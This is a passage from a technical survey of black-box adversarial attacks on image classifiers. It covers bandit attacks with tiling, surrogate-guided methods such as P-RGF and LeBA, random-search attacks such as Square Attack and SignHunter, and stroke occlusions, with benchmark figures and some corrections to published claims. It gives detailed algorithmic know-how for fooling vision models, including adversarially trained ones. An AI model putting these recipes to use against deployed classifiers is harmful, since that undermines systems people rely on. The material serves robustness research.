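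The update in step 4 depends on the norm. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker adds the new evidence to the old and moves the image a distance h along the result:

v ← v + ηΔ
x ← Π(x + h · v/‖v‖₂)

Here η sets how strongly each new measurement counts, and Π is the same projection as in PGD. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every entry of v stays between −1 and 1. The attacker converts each entry to p = (v + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 and works like a degree of belief that the gradient is positive at that pixel value. The update, known as exponentiated gradients, is

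p ← p·exp(ηΔ) / [p·exp(ηΔ) + (1 − p)·exp(−ηΔ)]
v ← 2p − 1

An entry with v = 0 has p = 0.5, so neither sign is favoured. If ηΔ is 0.5 for that entry, p rises to 0.73 and v to 0.46. A second measurement of the same size brings v to 0.76 rather than 0.92, since the steps shrink as v nears 1. The attack then moves the image by h along the sign of each entry, as in PGD.

### Tiling

Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the attacker divides the image into square tiles and keeps one entry of v per tile and colour. Before querying or moving the image, the attacker copies each entry to all the pixels in its tile. Ilyas and colleagues used tiles of 6 by 6 pixels on ImageNet. For Inception v3, this gives about 50 by 50 tiles in three colours, or 7,500 entries instead of 268,203.

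By the √(k/d) rule for k random probes in d dimensions, cutting d by 36 multiplies the expected cosine by 6. But tiles can capture only part of the gradient. Let A be the cosine between the gradient and its tiled version, in which each entry is the average over its tile. The expected cosine becomes

A · √(36k/d) = 6A · √(k/d)

With 100 probes on Inception v3, the cosine is 0.019 without tiles and 0.116A with them. If A were 0.5, tiling would triple the cosine.

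Tiling breaks even at A = 1/6. This is also roughly the value for a gradient whose neighbouring entries are unrelated, because averaging over 36 unrelated entries preserves about 1/36 of the squared length. On such a gradient, tiling would neither help nor hurt on average, so any similarity between neighbours makes it beneficial. When Ilyas and colleagues compared gradients with their tiled versions on 5,000 ImageNet images, the cosine stayed fairly high even for large tiles. However, tiling lets the attacker change the image only in blocks, and some images may require a finer pattern.

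### Results of the bandit attack

The main test was an untargeted attack on Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Ilyas and colleagues list the other settings in the appendix of the 2019 conference version: 10,000 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and an ℓ2 budget of 5.0. The average query counts include only successful attacks.

| Attack | ℓ∞ failure rate | ℓ∞ mean queries | ℓ2 failure rate | ℓ2 mean queries |
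|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandit, memory only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 30.4% | 2,690 |
| Bandit, memory and tiling | 4.6% | 1,117 | 15.5% | 1,858 |

The paper's text overstates some of these gains. It reports that the attack with both priors fails six times less often than NES under the ℓ∞ budget and three times less often under the ℓ2 budget, but the ratios in the table are 4.8 and 2.2. It also reports that the attack needs five times fewer ℓ2 queries on the images where NES succeeded, but the averages on those images are 2,938 for NES and 999 for the attack, a factor of 2.9.

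Under the ℓ∞ budget, memory and tiling each cut failures by about half or more. Under the ℓ2 budget, memory made little difference. One likely reason is that NES used only 10 queries per step in the ℓ2 test and could take up to 1,000 steps. Each step builds on the image left by the previous ones, so an attack with many steps that use few queries each already combines information from earlier steps, somewhat as memory does.

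The gains varied more on other networks. Ilyas and colleagues had tuned the attack's settings on Inception v3 and kept them for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. With both priors, the ℓ∞ failure rate fell from 10.4% to 3.4% on ResNet-50 but only from 10.5% to 8.4% on VGG-16. Under the ℓ2 budget, the failure rate barely changed on ResNet-50 and rose from 11.6% to 17.2% on VGG-16. *Prior Convictions* claims that the method consistently outperforms NES on these networks, which is true of average query counts but not of success rates.

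The largest improvement came on CIFAR-10, where the failure rate of untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on an Inception v3 network fell from 22% to 0.6% with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and the same query limit. This test favours tiling because Ilyas and colleagues enlarged the 32 by 32 images to 299 by 299 pixels and used 10 by 10 tiles, so each tile covered roughly one original pixel.

### The value of a surrogate's gradient

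An attacker with a surrogate model can compute its gradient at any image without querying the target. Let α be the cosine between this gradient and the target's. Reaching the same cosine with k random probes requires √(k/d) = α, so k = α²d. On Inception v3, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 0.1, or 84 degrees from the true gradient, is therefore as accurate as an estimate from about 2,700 random probes at every step.

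The trouble is that the attacker doesn't know α, and it varies from image to image and from step to step. Cheng, Dong and colleagues address this in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) with prior-guided random gradient-free estimation (P-RGF). They tilt each random probe towards the surrogate's gradient. If s is that gradient scaled to length 1, each probe is

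u = √λ · s + √(1 − λ) · r

where r is a random unit vector at right angles to s, and λ is the share of the probe's squared length that lies along s. The attacker measures the slope of the loss along each probe and averages the weighted probes as usual. With λ = 1/d the probes behave like ordinary random ones, and with λ = 1 the estimate is simply the surrogate's gradient.

Cheng and colleagues derive the λ that minimises the expected error of the estimate once the attacker has scaled it as well as possible. For k probes in d dimensions,

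λ = 0 if α² ≤ 1/(d + 2k − 2)
λ = 1 if α² ≥ (2k − 1)/(d + 2k − 2)

and between these limits λ rises with α. Their experiments used 50 probes per step. On Inception v3, the lower limit is then a cosine of 0.0019, and the upper limit is a cosine of 0.019. A surrogate only 1.1 degrees better than a right angle is thus enough to make the 50 probes superfluous. The attacker then follows the surrogate for that step and saves the queries.

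To estimate α, the attacker first queries the target a short distance along s. This gives the slope in that direction, which equals α times the length of the target's gradient, so dividing by that length gives α. To estimate the length, the attacker measures the slope along ten random unit vectors. The squared slope along such a vector is on average 1/d of the gradient's squared length, so the attacker multiplies the mean squared slope by d and takes the square root. With ten vectors, the resulting length is typically off by about a fifth. Since the length changes slowly, the attacker re-estimates it only every ten steps.

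The ImageNet tests used 1,000 images, untargeted attacks, a ResNet-152 surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. The ℓ2 budget was √(0.001d), or about 16.4 for Inception v3, more than three times the budget in *Prior Convictions*. Each table cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries over successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 95.5%, 1,718 | 98.7%, 1,081 | 98.4%, 969 |
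| Bandit, memory and tiling | 97.2%, 874 | 94.9%, 278 | 96.8%, 512 |
| Random probes | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| Random probes, tiling | 99.1%, 910 | 100.0%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| P-RGF | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| P-RGF, tiling | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |

The surrogate reduced the average number of queries by 43% on Inception v3 and by 61% on ResNet-50, which closely resembles the surrogate. The priors overlap to some extent, because the surrogate reduced queries by only 29% on Inception v3 when the attacker was already tiling.

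Random probes with tiling and no carried-over estimate did about as well as the bandit attack on Inception v3, with a higher success rate and nearly the same number of queries. Tiling may therefore account for more of the bandit attack's advantage than carrying over the estimate does. On VGG-16, the bandit attack was faster than NES but failed more often, as it had in the ℓ2 test by Ilyas and colleagues.

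### When the surrogate points the wrong way

A surrogate's gradient s can have a negative cosine with the target's, so following it would lower the loss. This is harmless if the attacker tests the direction, because a query along s shows the loss falling and the attacker then reverses s. A gradient at a right angle to the target's is worse, because neither it nor its reverse helps. In that case, P-RGF sets λ to zero, which keeps the probes away from s entirely.

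An attacker who gives the surrogate a fixed weight loses this protection. If α is zero and λ is 0.5, half of each probe's squared length lies along a useless direction, and the formula for the expected error implies that the estimate is only as accurate as one made with half the queries. In tests by Cheng and colleagues with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, untargeted success on Inception v3 fell from 94.4% with plain random probes to 85.4% with λ fixed at 0.5. The errors of random probes differ from step to step and largely cancel, but a surrogate's gradient changes slowly, so it probably repeats the same error many times.

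Choosing λ by the formula brought the success rate back to 93.8% and reduced the average number of queries from 1,565 to 979. Under this budget, the surrogate saved queries but did not raise the success rate.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a simpler method that estimates the gradient with ordinary random probes and adds the surrogate's gradient to the result. The best weights are roughly proportional to each part's cosine with the true gradient. If the two parts are at right angles, with cosines α and β, the combination has a cosine of √(α² + β²). With α = 0.1 for the surrogate and 50 probes, for which β is about 0.014, the combined cosine is 0.101, about 1% more than the surrogate's alone. The attacker can therefore usually skip the probes while the surrogate is good. On undefended networks, this method performed about as well as tilting the probes.

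The surrogate generally becomes less useful as an attack proceeds, so the attacker has to rely more on queries later. During the attack on Inception v3, the average cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's fell, and the best λ fell with it.

A surrogate helps more when the target's outputs are noisy, because the surrogate's gradient doesn't contain that noise. One defence randomly transforms each image before classifying it, so the outputs of two queries may differ because of the transformation rather than the attacker's change. Against Inception v3 with this defence, plain random probes succeeded on 19.5% of images in the ℓ2 test. P-RGF succeeded on 60.4%, and adding the surrogate's gradient to the estimate raised this to 72.8%.

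### Searching among several surrogates

With several surrogates, the attacker can search every direction that a mixture of their gradients can produce, called the span of the gradients. Suppose five surrogates have gradients at right angles to one another, each with a cosine of 0.1 with the target's gradient. The attacker measures the slope along each gradient and weights it accordingly. The best mixture has a cosine of √5 × 0.1, or about 0.22, with the target's gradient. Matching this would take about 13,000 random probes, while the measurements need only six queries, including one at the current image. Networks trained on the same data tend to share some of their errors, so the real gain is smaller.

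The Subspace attack of 2019 draws its probes from the gradients of a set of reference models. It did not do especially well when Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested it on Inception v3 in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020). In untargeted attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 16.4 and a limit of 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 96.6% of images and needed 1,636 queries on average, about twice as many as the bandit attack. But the Subspace attack had no settings for ℓ2 budgets, so Yang and colleagues had to adapt its existing ones, and they gave it the same surrogate as their own attack rather than a large set of reference models.

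More recent evidence favours using several surrogates. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* adds surrogate gradients to an attack that uses only the target's predicted labels and tries to shrink the change to the image. Using five surrogates instead of two made the final change about 25% smaller on a ResNet-101 and about 45% smaller on two vision transformers, Swin and GC ViT, which were harder to attack.

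### Warm starts

A surrogate can also supply the starting image. In a warm start, the attacker runs a transfer attack on the surrogate and then begins querying from the result. If that image already fools the target, a single query confirms it. If not, it may still be closer to the decision boundary than the original image.

Yang and colleagues combined warm starts with SimBA, a search that changes one part of the image at a time and keeps the changes that help the attack. Their first version, SimBA+, picks each pixel with probability proportional to the size of the surrogate's gradient there and spreads each change smoothly over neighbouring pixels. SimBA++ also starts from a transfer attack and repeats it at intervals between rounds of querying, which helps the search when it gets stuck.

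The table shows untargeted results on 1,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ2 budget of 16.4, a ResNet-152 surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. LeBA is a version of SimBA++ that also retrains the surrogate. Square Attack is a random search that uses no surrogate.

| Attack | Inception v3: success, mean queries | VGG-16: success, mean queries | Inception-ResNet-v2: success, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
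| Transfer attack alone | 49.0%, none | 51.3%, none | 44.5%, none |
| P-RGF, tiling | 99.0%, 637 | 99.8%, 393 | 93.6%, 1,365 |
| SimBA | 97.8%, 875 | 100.0%, 423 | 92.0%, 1,516 |
| SimBA+ | 98.2%, 725 | 100.0%, 366 | 92.5%, 1,235 |
| SimBA++ | 99.2%, 296 | 99.9%, 166 | 95.8%, 555 |
| LeBA | 99.4%, 244 | 99.9%, 146 | 96.6%, 514 |
| Square Attack | 99.4%, 352 | 100.0%, 142 | 94.9%, 670 |

Using the surrogate only to choose pixels saved 17% of queries on Inception v3, and adding the transfer attack saved a further 59%. The overall average was 296 queries per image, but the transfer attack succeeded on about half the images at the start, so the other half must have taken nearly 600 queries each on average.

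Square Attack is a harder baseline to beat for all these methods. It uses no surrogate, yet it needed fewer queries than P-RGF on all three networks. LeBA, which combines a good search method with a surrogate, needed about 31% fewer queries than Square Attack on Inception v3 and 23% fewer on Inception-ResNet-v2, the two harder networks, but slightly more on VGG-16. In these tests, a good search method helped about as much as a surrogate.

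The advantage held against defended networks. Yang and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 hardened by adversarial training, under the same limits. The transfer attack alone succeeded on 39.2% of images, while LeBA succeeded on 98.9% with an average of 355 queries and Square Attack on 98.5% with an average of 388. The ℓ2 budget was generous, so the high success rates do not mean that adversarial training is useless under tighter limits.

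### Surrogates that learn from the queries

Most query attacks use each answer once and then discard it. LeBA, short for Learnable Black-Box Attack, also uses the answers to make the surrogate more like the target. Each pair of queries shows how much the target's log probability for a label changes when the attacker moves the image from x to x′. The surrogate's gradient predicts this change too, as the inner product of the gradient with x′ − x. Yang and colleagues train the surrogate so that

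⟨gₛ, x′ − x⟩ ≈ γ(log P′ − log P)

where gₛ is the surrogate's gradient, P and P′ are the target's probabilities before and after the change, and γ corrects for a difference in scale between the two networks. The training adjusts the surrogate's weights to change its gradient, which requires second derivatives, but these cost no queries. A second, smaller term in the training loss matches the surrogate's probabilities to the target's. The attacker retrains after every 24 recorded answers.

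This reduced the average on Inception v3 from 296 queries to 244. Matching the gradients helped more than matching the probabilities, with an average of 258 queries for gradients alone and 277 for probabilities alone. The retrained surrogate also helped on new images. Yang and colleagues froze it after the first 1,000 images and attacked another 1,000, which took an average of 151 queries, compared with 183 using the original surrogate. These two averages are not comparable with those for the first set, because the second set was a separate random sample of images that Inception v3 had classified correctly.

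The number of queries saved by retraining depends on the surrogate, although Yang and colleagues conclude that the method is not sensitive to that choice. With a VGG-16 in place of the ResNet-152, the attack on Inception v3 took 338 queries on average with retraining and 337 without. Retraining did raise the success rate, from 98.7% to 99.1%.

*Contract And Conquer* (2026) trains a surrogate to imitate the target around a single image, rather than across a whole data set as Papernot's substitute does. The attacker collects the target's outputs for the attacked image and a small set of others, and trains the surrogate until it reproduces those outputs with confidence. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the surrogate, using gradient steps with momentum, and repeats the cycle.

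According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), CGAttack uses surrogate models to learn a probability distribution over adversarial changes for a given image. The attacker keeps some of the learned parameters fixed and adjusts the rest by querying the target. The Simulator attack, which *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) groups with LeBA, trains a model to imitate the target's responses and updates it throughout the attack.

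### How far the results depend on the surrogate

The widest comparison, *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), tested 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. Its results support combining surrogates with queries. The best score-based attack was MCG, which uses surrogates. Score-based attacks with surrogates, including P-RGF and CGAttack, also needed fewer queries and smaller changes to the image than those without.

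But the surrogates in such tests are unusually good. Suya and colleagues use the term "hybrid attacks" for those that combine surrogates with queries. In their classification, all the hybrid attacks that use pretrained surrogates and receive every score assume that the surrogate's training data match the target's. The ResNet-152 in the tests of P-RGF and LeBA was trained on ImageNet, as were the networks under attack. An attacker facing a commercial service with private training data and different labels would probably have a surrogate with a lower cosine α. Since a surrogate is worth α²d probes, halving α from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts its value on Inception v3 from about 2,700 probes to 670.

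Comparisons can also mislead when only one of the attacks has a surrogate model. When Suya and colleagues also gave surrogate models to an attack that a published paper had reported as weaker, the paper's claim that the other attack was superior no longer held.

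## Random search without gradient estimates

In random search, the attacker proposes a change to the image, keeps it if the loss moves in the right direction, and otherwise tries another. Every query tests an image that could itself be the finished adversarial example, whereas an attack that estimates gradients uses most of its queries to make the estimates. NES, for example, updates the image only after a whole batch of queries. Because random search only compares two scores, it still works where the gradient is misleading.

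The hard part of random search is choosing which changes to try. About half of small random changes help, but each helps very little because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Successful methods try large changes of a kind that classifiers are sensitive to.

### Corners of the allowed region

Under an ℓ∞ budget, FGSM shows which changes are worth proposing. It moves every pixel value by the full +ε or −ε, which is the best change if the loss is roughly linear. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes the allowed region as a cube with one dimension per pixel value and the best point as one of its corners.

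White-box attacks end up near corners even though the true loss is not linear. When Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, most pixel values had changed by the full +ε or −ε, and the results on ImageNet were similar. The exceptions include pixels too close to black or white to change by the full amount.

The attacker therefore needs to search only for the signs of the changes. For Inception v3 that still leaves 2²⁶⁸²⁰³ corners, so every method needs a way to change many signs at once. Signs alone aren't enough under an ℓ2 budget, because the allowed region is a ball without corners, and the best point for a linear loss also depends on the relative sizes of the gradient's entries.

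### SimBA, the parsimonious attack and SignHunter

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, a simple search that measures changes by their ℓ2 length. The attacker starts with a set of directions at right angles to one another, such as single pixel values or smooth wave patterns. At each step, they pick an unused direction q and add 0.2q to the image. If the probability of the true label falls, they keep the change. If not, they try subtracting 0.2q, and if that fails too, they move on to another direction. Each step takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries.

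Guo and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 images and up to 10,000 steps each. SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images when it changed single pixel values (1,665 queries on average) and on 97.8% when it used low-frequency waves (1,283 queries). Waves needed fewer queries because adding or subtracting one lowered the true label's probability 98% of the time, compared with 73% for a single pixel value. These tests had no perturbation budget, and the average ℓ2 length of the changes was 3.98 for pixels and 3.06 for waves.

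Because the directions are at right angles to each other, T kept steps produce a change of length 0.2√T, so an ℓ2 budget of 5 allows only 625 kept steps. The attacker also cannot correct a poor step later, because no remaining direction overlaps with it.

The parsimonious attack by Moon and colleagues searches the corners directly. It divides a pattern of 256 by 256 pixels, later enlarged to the size of the image, into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 192 blocks over three colours. All blocks start at −ε. The attacker switches blocks to +ε where this raises the loss, switches some back where that helps, then splits every block into four and repeats.

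To save queries, the attacker remembers how much each block gained when last tested and retests only the most promising one. This always finds the best block if gains can only shrink as other blocks switch, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel example in which the property fails, because raising one pixel gains 0.57 when the other is low but 1.43 when the other is high.

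In untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the parsimonious attack succeeded on 98.5% of images, compared with 94.9% for the bandit attack and 80.3% for NES. With a budget of 0.01, the rates fell to 81.3%, 72.4% and 48.2%, while PGD, a white-box attack, still succeeded on nearly every image.

SignHunter, from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), also sets signs over coarse regions before refining them, but it does so to recover the signs of the gradient. One test used an Inception v3 network trained partly on adversarial examples from other networks to defend against transfer attacks. Attacks transferred from a substitute model gave an error rate of 33.4%, while SignHunter reached 40.61% after 20 queries and 90.75% after 1,000. A defence that weakens transfer attacks may therefore give little protection against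 an attacker who can query the model.

### Square Attack step by step

The parsimonious attack and SignHunter both confine their changes to a grid. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, let the blocks fall anywhere. Their attack follows the margin

M(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x′)

where f_k is the classifier's score for label k and y is the true label. The margin is positive while the classifier is right, and the attack has succeeded once it falls below zero.

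Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel (red, green or blue) moves by +ε or −ε at random. The attacker queries this image and then repeats these steps:

1. Set the side h of a square so that it covers a share p of the image. At first p is 5%.
2. Place the square at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, draw one random sign and add +2ε or −2ε to that channel throughout the square.
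4. Clip every value to within ε of the original image and to the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Query the result. Keep it if the margin has fallen, and stop if the margin is negative.

The change in step 3 is doubled so that values in the square end up at −ε or +ε. If the sign is positive, a value at −ε moves to +ε, and a value already at +ε overshoots and is clipped back to +ε. After clipping, each channel has the same change throughout the square, except at pixels near black or white. A later square can overwrite an earlier one, so the attacker can undo mistakes that SimBA would have to keep.

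The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With a limit of 10,000 queries, p halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. On the 299 by 299 images of Inception v3, the side falls from 67 pixels to 47 after the first ten steps and to 4 by the end. Large squares make quick progress early, and the later, smaller ones can improve the pattern while leaving most of it unchanged.

### Why squares, and what the proof covers

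Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the shape by the first layer of a convolutional network. A filter of s by s pixels computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it. The attacker does not know the weights, but the filter's output can change most when all the pixels under it have changed. A changed rectangle of a by b pixels contains the whole filter at

(a − s + 1)(b − s + 1)

positions. With 36 changed pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square gives 16 such positions, a 3 by 12 rectangle gives 10, and a 2 by 18 strip gives none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square gives the most.

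This argument concerns only the largest possible change in the first layer's output, which occurs when the signs of the pixel changes match the signs of the filter's weights. Square Attack gives each channel a single sign within the square, so the output of a filter whose weights sum to zero in each channel would change only at the square's edges.

The argument for using a single sign is instead that neighbouring gradient entries are similar, which tiling also exploits. If all the gradient entries in a square of side h have the same sign and size a, changing every pixel with the same sign shifts the loss by 2εah². If each pixel's sign is chosen independently, most of the effect cancels and the typical shift is about 2εah. A single sign is therefore about 50 times as effective for a square 50 pixels wide.

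Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that when random search runs for T steps on a smooth function, the smallest expected gradient length falls in proportion to 1/√T. Their proof requires the random changes to average to zero, have a bounded average squared length, and overlap on average with every possible direction.

Square Attack does not meet the last condition. Suppose the gradient forms a checkerboard, with its sign alternating from pixel to pixel. The effects of a change with one sign per channel then cancel exactly in any 2 by 2 square. The proof covers a variant that draws an independent sign for every pixel in the square, and this variant needs about twice as many queries as Square Attack on ResNet-50.

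The guarantee is limited even for the variant. The proof leaves out the perturbation budget and assumes a smooth network, but ResNet-50 and VGG-16 use ReLU activations, which are not differentiable at zero. The proof also shows only that the search reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, which need not be an adversarial example.

### How much each design choice adds

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested untargeted variants of the attack on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Every variant succeeded on every image, so the results differ only in the number of queries. In the rows with random pixels, the attack changes as many pixels as a square would contain but scatters them over the image.

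| Pixels changed | Random signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | One per pixel and channel | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Random pixels | One per pixel and channel | Random signs | 393 | 132 |
| Random pixels | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per pixel and channel | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
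| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random signs | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Using one sign per channel saves 52% of queries when the pixels form a square, but only 15% when they are scattered. One would expect this if neighbouring gradient entries tend to have the same sign and distant ones do not. The striped start mainly speeds up attacks on easy images, cutting the median from 26 queries to 11 but the mean only from 91 to 73.

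Even the crudest variants do surprisingly well. In a test with the same network and limits, the bandit attack averaged 727 queries and failed on 1.4% of images, while flipping the signs of scattered pixels took about 400 queries and never failed. Much of the advantage over gradient estimation therefore comes from moving between corners of the allowed perturbation set and keeping the changes that help, even without using squares.

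The attack is not very sensitive to its main setting, the starting size of its squares. The average stayed below 140 queries for starting sizes from 1.25% to 40% of the image. Ten runs with different random seeds averaged 72 queries, with a standard deviation of 2.

### Results on ImageNet

The main comparison used 1,000 ImageNet images, untargeted attacks, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Each table cell gives the failure rate and the mean number of queries per successful attack. The figures for the parsimonious attack come from Moon and colleagues' own test on 10,000 images.

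| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, memory and tiling | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722 | not tested | not tested |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 | 0.1%, 129 | 0.3%, 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |

On VGG-16, Square Attack needed a median of one query, so the random stripes were enough for at least half the images. SignHunter needed a median of 43 queries on the same model.

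The bandit attack did better here than in *Prior Convictions*, especially on VGG-16. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the original code selected images for the test without first rescaling their pixel values as the networks require. They fixed this error before rerunning the attack, so it accounts for at least part of the earlier poor results on VGG-16.

A perturbation budget of 0.05 leaves visible changes. At 4/255, or about 0.016, the changes are hard to see. With this smaller budget, Square Attack failed on 5.4% of images on Inception v3, 0.3% on ResNet-50 and 0.5% on VGG-16, and the mean number of queries rose to 1,013, 652 and 424 respectively.

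Square Attack is weaker under an ℓ2 budget, where changing one part of the image more means changing another part less. The ℓ2 version picks two square windows, removes the existing change from one and uses the freed budget to change the other. With a budget of 5 and the same query limit, it failed on 7.1% of images on Inception v3, 0.7% on ResNet-50 and 0.8% on VGG-16. The bandit attack failed more often on the three models, at 9.8%, 6.8% and 10.2% respectively. SimBA with wave patterns failed on 35.5% of images on Inception v3, and its success rate stopped rising once its changes had used up the budget.

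For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin with the negative log probability of the target label. They suggest that the margin works poorly here because the strongest competing label keeps changing, so successive changes to the image tend to cancel out. On Inception v3, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 100,000 queries, the attack succeeded on all 1,000 images with an average of 4,584 queries. The parsimonious attack also had a failure rate of 0.0% but averaged 7,184 queries, and the bandit attack failed on 7.5% of images.

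The order reversed for targeted attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 5. With 60,000 queries per image, Square Attack failed on 33.5% of 200 images, the bandit attack on 24.5% and SimBA on 25.5%.

### Does the attack depend on convolution?

The argument for squares depends on the network being convolutional, and Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the stripes because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to them. Attacks on vision transformers can test whether both choices also work on a different architecture. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* reports untargeted attacks on Inception v3 and ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, with 1,000 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. RIBA is the paper's own attack.

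| Attack | Inception v3: success, mean and median queries | ViT-B/16: success, mean and median queries |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 84.8%, 1,567, 1,021 | 80.4%, 1,154, 690 |
| Square Attack | 99.6%, 221, 31 | 99.9%, 204, 102 |
| RIBA | 99.2%, 239, 66 | 100%, 311, 79 |

Against the transformer, Square Attack succeeded on almost every image, with about the same mean number of queries as on Inception v3. Its median was more than three times as high, so it had fewer quick successes. The paper concludes that the striped start works poorly on transformers. The figures fit this explanation, but a direct test would compare different starts on the same transformer.

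The search evidently works on networks without convolution, possibly because a vision transformer also begins by taking weighted sums over small patches of pixels, here 16 by 16. A large square can cover whole patches, as it covers whole filters in a convolutional network.

Other comparisons also suggest that convolution does not in itself make a network easy to attack. Zheng and colleagues measured the number of queries relative to the success rate in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on five ImageNet networks. For most attacks, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, were both harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They attribute the difference to smoother decision boundaries in the newer networks, based on plots around three images.

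### Search guided by reinforcement learning

Square Attack makes little use of rejected proposals, since the next square is as random as the last. RIBA stores every result and uses it to choose better proposals. For each image, it maintains a normal distribution over small patterns of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours and trains a tiny network, the critic, to predict how well a pattern will work. It draws a pattern, queries the target, and adds the result to the critic's training data. It then adjusts the distribution towards patterns that the critic predicts will work well. This last step uses the critic's gradients, so it requires no queries to the target.

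A squashing function keeps every change within the ℓ∞ budget, so the results are comparable with those of Square Attack. The paper reports that RIBA's median query count on ViT-B/16 was 22.5% lower, but its mean was 52% higher, so it needed fewer queries for the typical image and many more for some others. On Inception v3, RIBA was slower on most images but averaged 2,069 queries on the hardest 5%, against 2,779 for Square Attack. Learning from past queries seems to help there on images that can't be fooled quickly.

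RIBA can also test several patterns at once, because its choice of each pattern does not depend on the result of the previous one. In untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, sending eight patterns at a time reduced the average number of calls from 107 to 24. The total number of images sent rose to about 190, so this helps only if the attacker is limited by time or calls rather than images.

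### Structured occlusions

Random search can also optimise visible marks. In *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), the attacker paints thin coloured rectangles over the image. For each new stroke, the attacker tries 25 random combinations of position, angle and colour and keeps the best. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, the attacker removes one stroke at a time, tries 25 replacements, and keeps a replacement only if it improves the attack.

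The attack does not limit the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 size of its changes. A stroke can turn a black pixel white, which is 20 times the change that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows. If strokes cover 2% of a 224 by 224 image and change every value they cover by half the full range, the total change has an ℓ2 norm of about 27. Individual images can exceed 2% coverage, because the attack switches from adding strokes to replacing them based on the average coverage across all the images under attack.

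With a nominal coverage of 2% and 10,000 queries, untargeted attacks fooled ResNet-50 on 98.4% of 500 images, VGG-16 on 100% and ViT-B/16 on 95.2%. Gupta and colleagues also reran two patch attacks on ResNet-50, which succeeded on 95.8% and 92.4%. Replacing strokes helped more when less area was available, raising success on ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 84.6% at a nominal coverage of 1% and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%.

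Compact squares lose their advantage in this setting. On ResNet-50, strokes of 18 by 2 pixels succeeded on 99.4% of images, while squares of 6 by 6 pixels, which have the same area, succeeded on 93.0%. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained to withstand small ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 still mislabelled every image, after an average of 243 queries.

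## Attacks that see only labels or a few scores

An attacker who receives only a label usually can't tell whether a change to the image has helped. Let φ(x′) be +1 if the target gives the changed image x′ a label that meets the attack's goal, and −1 if it does not. Park, Miller and McLaughlin, in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, describe φ as a step function, which is constant over large regions and jumps only at the decision boundary. If both queries of a finite difference fall on the same side of the boundary, φ is the same for both and the estimated slope is zero. An NES estimate is also zero if all its probes fall on one side, however many the attacker uses.

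Label-only attacks therefore work at the boundary. Most begin with an image that already has a suitable label but looks nothing like the original, such as random noise for an untargeted attack or a photograph of the target class for a targeted one. The attacker then tries to

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ over all images x′ with φ(x′) = +1

Here the attacker has a wrong label from the start and must shrink the change to the image, whereas a score-based attack usually starts at the original image and looks for a wrong label nearby. If the perturbation budget is fixed at ε, the attacker can stop once the change is no larger than ε.

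### Finding the boundary by halving

The images on the straight line between the original x and an adversarial starting image x′ are

z(α) = (1 − α)x + αx′

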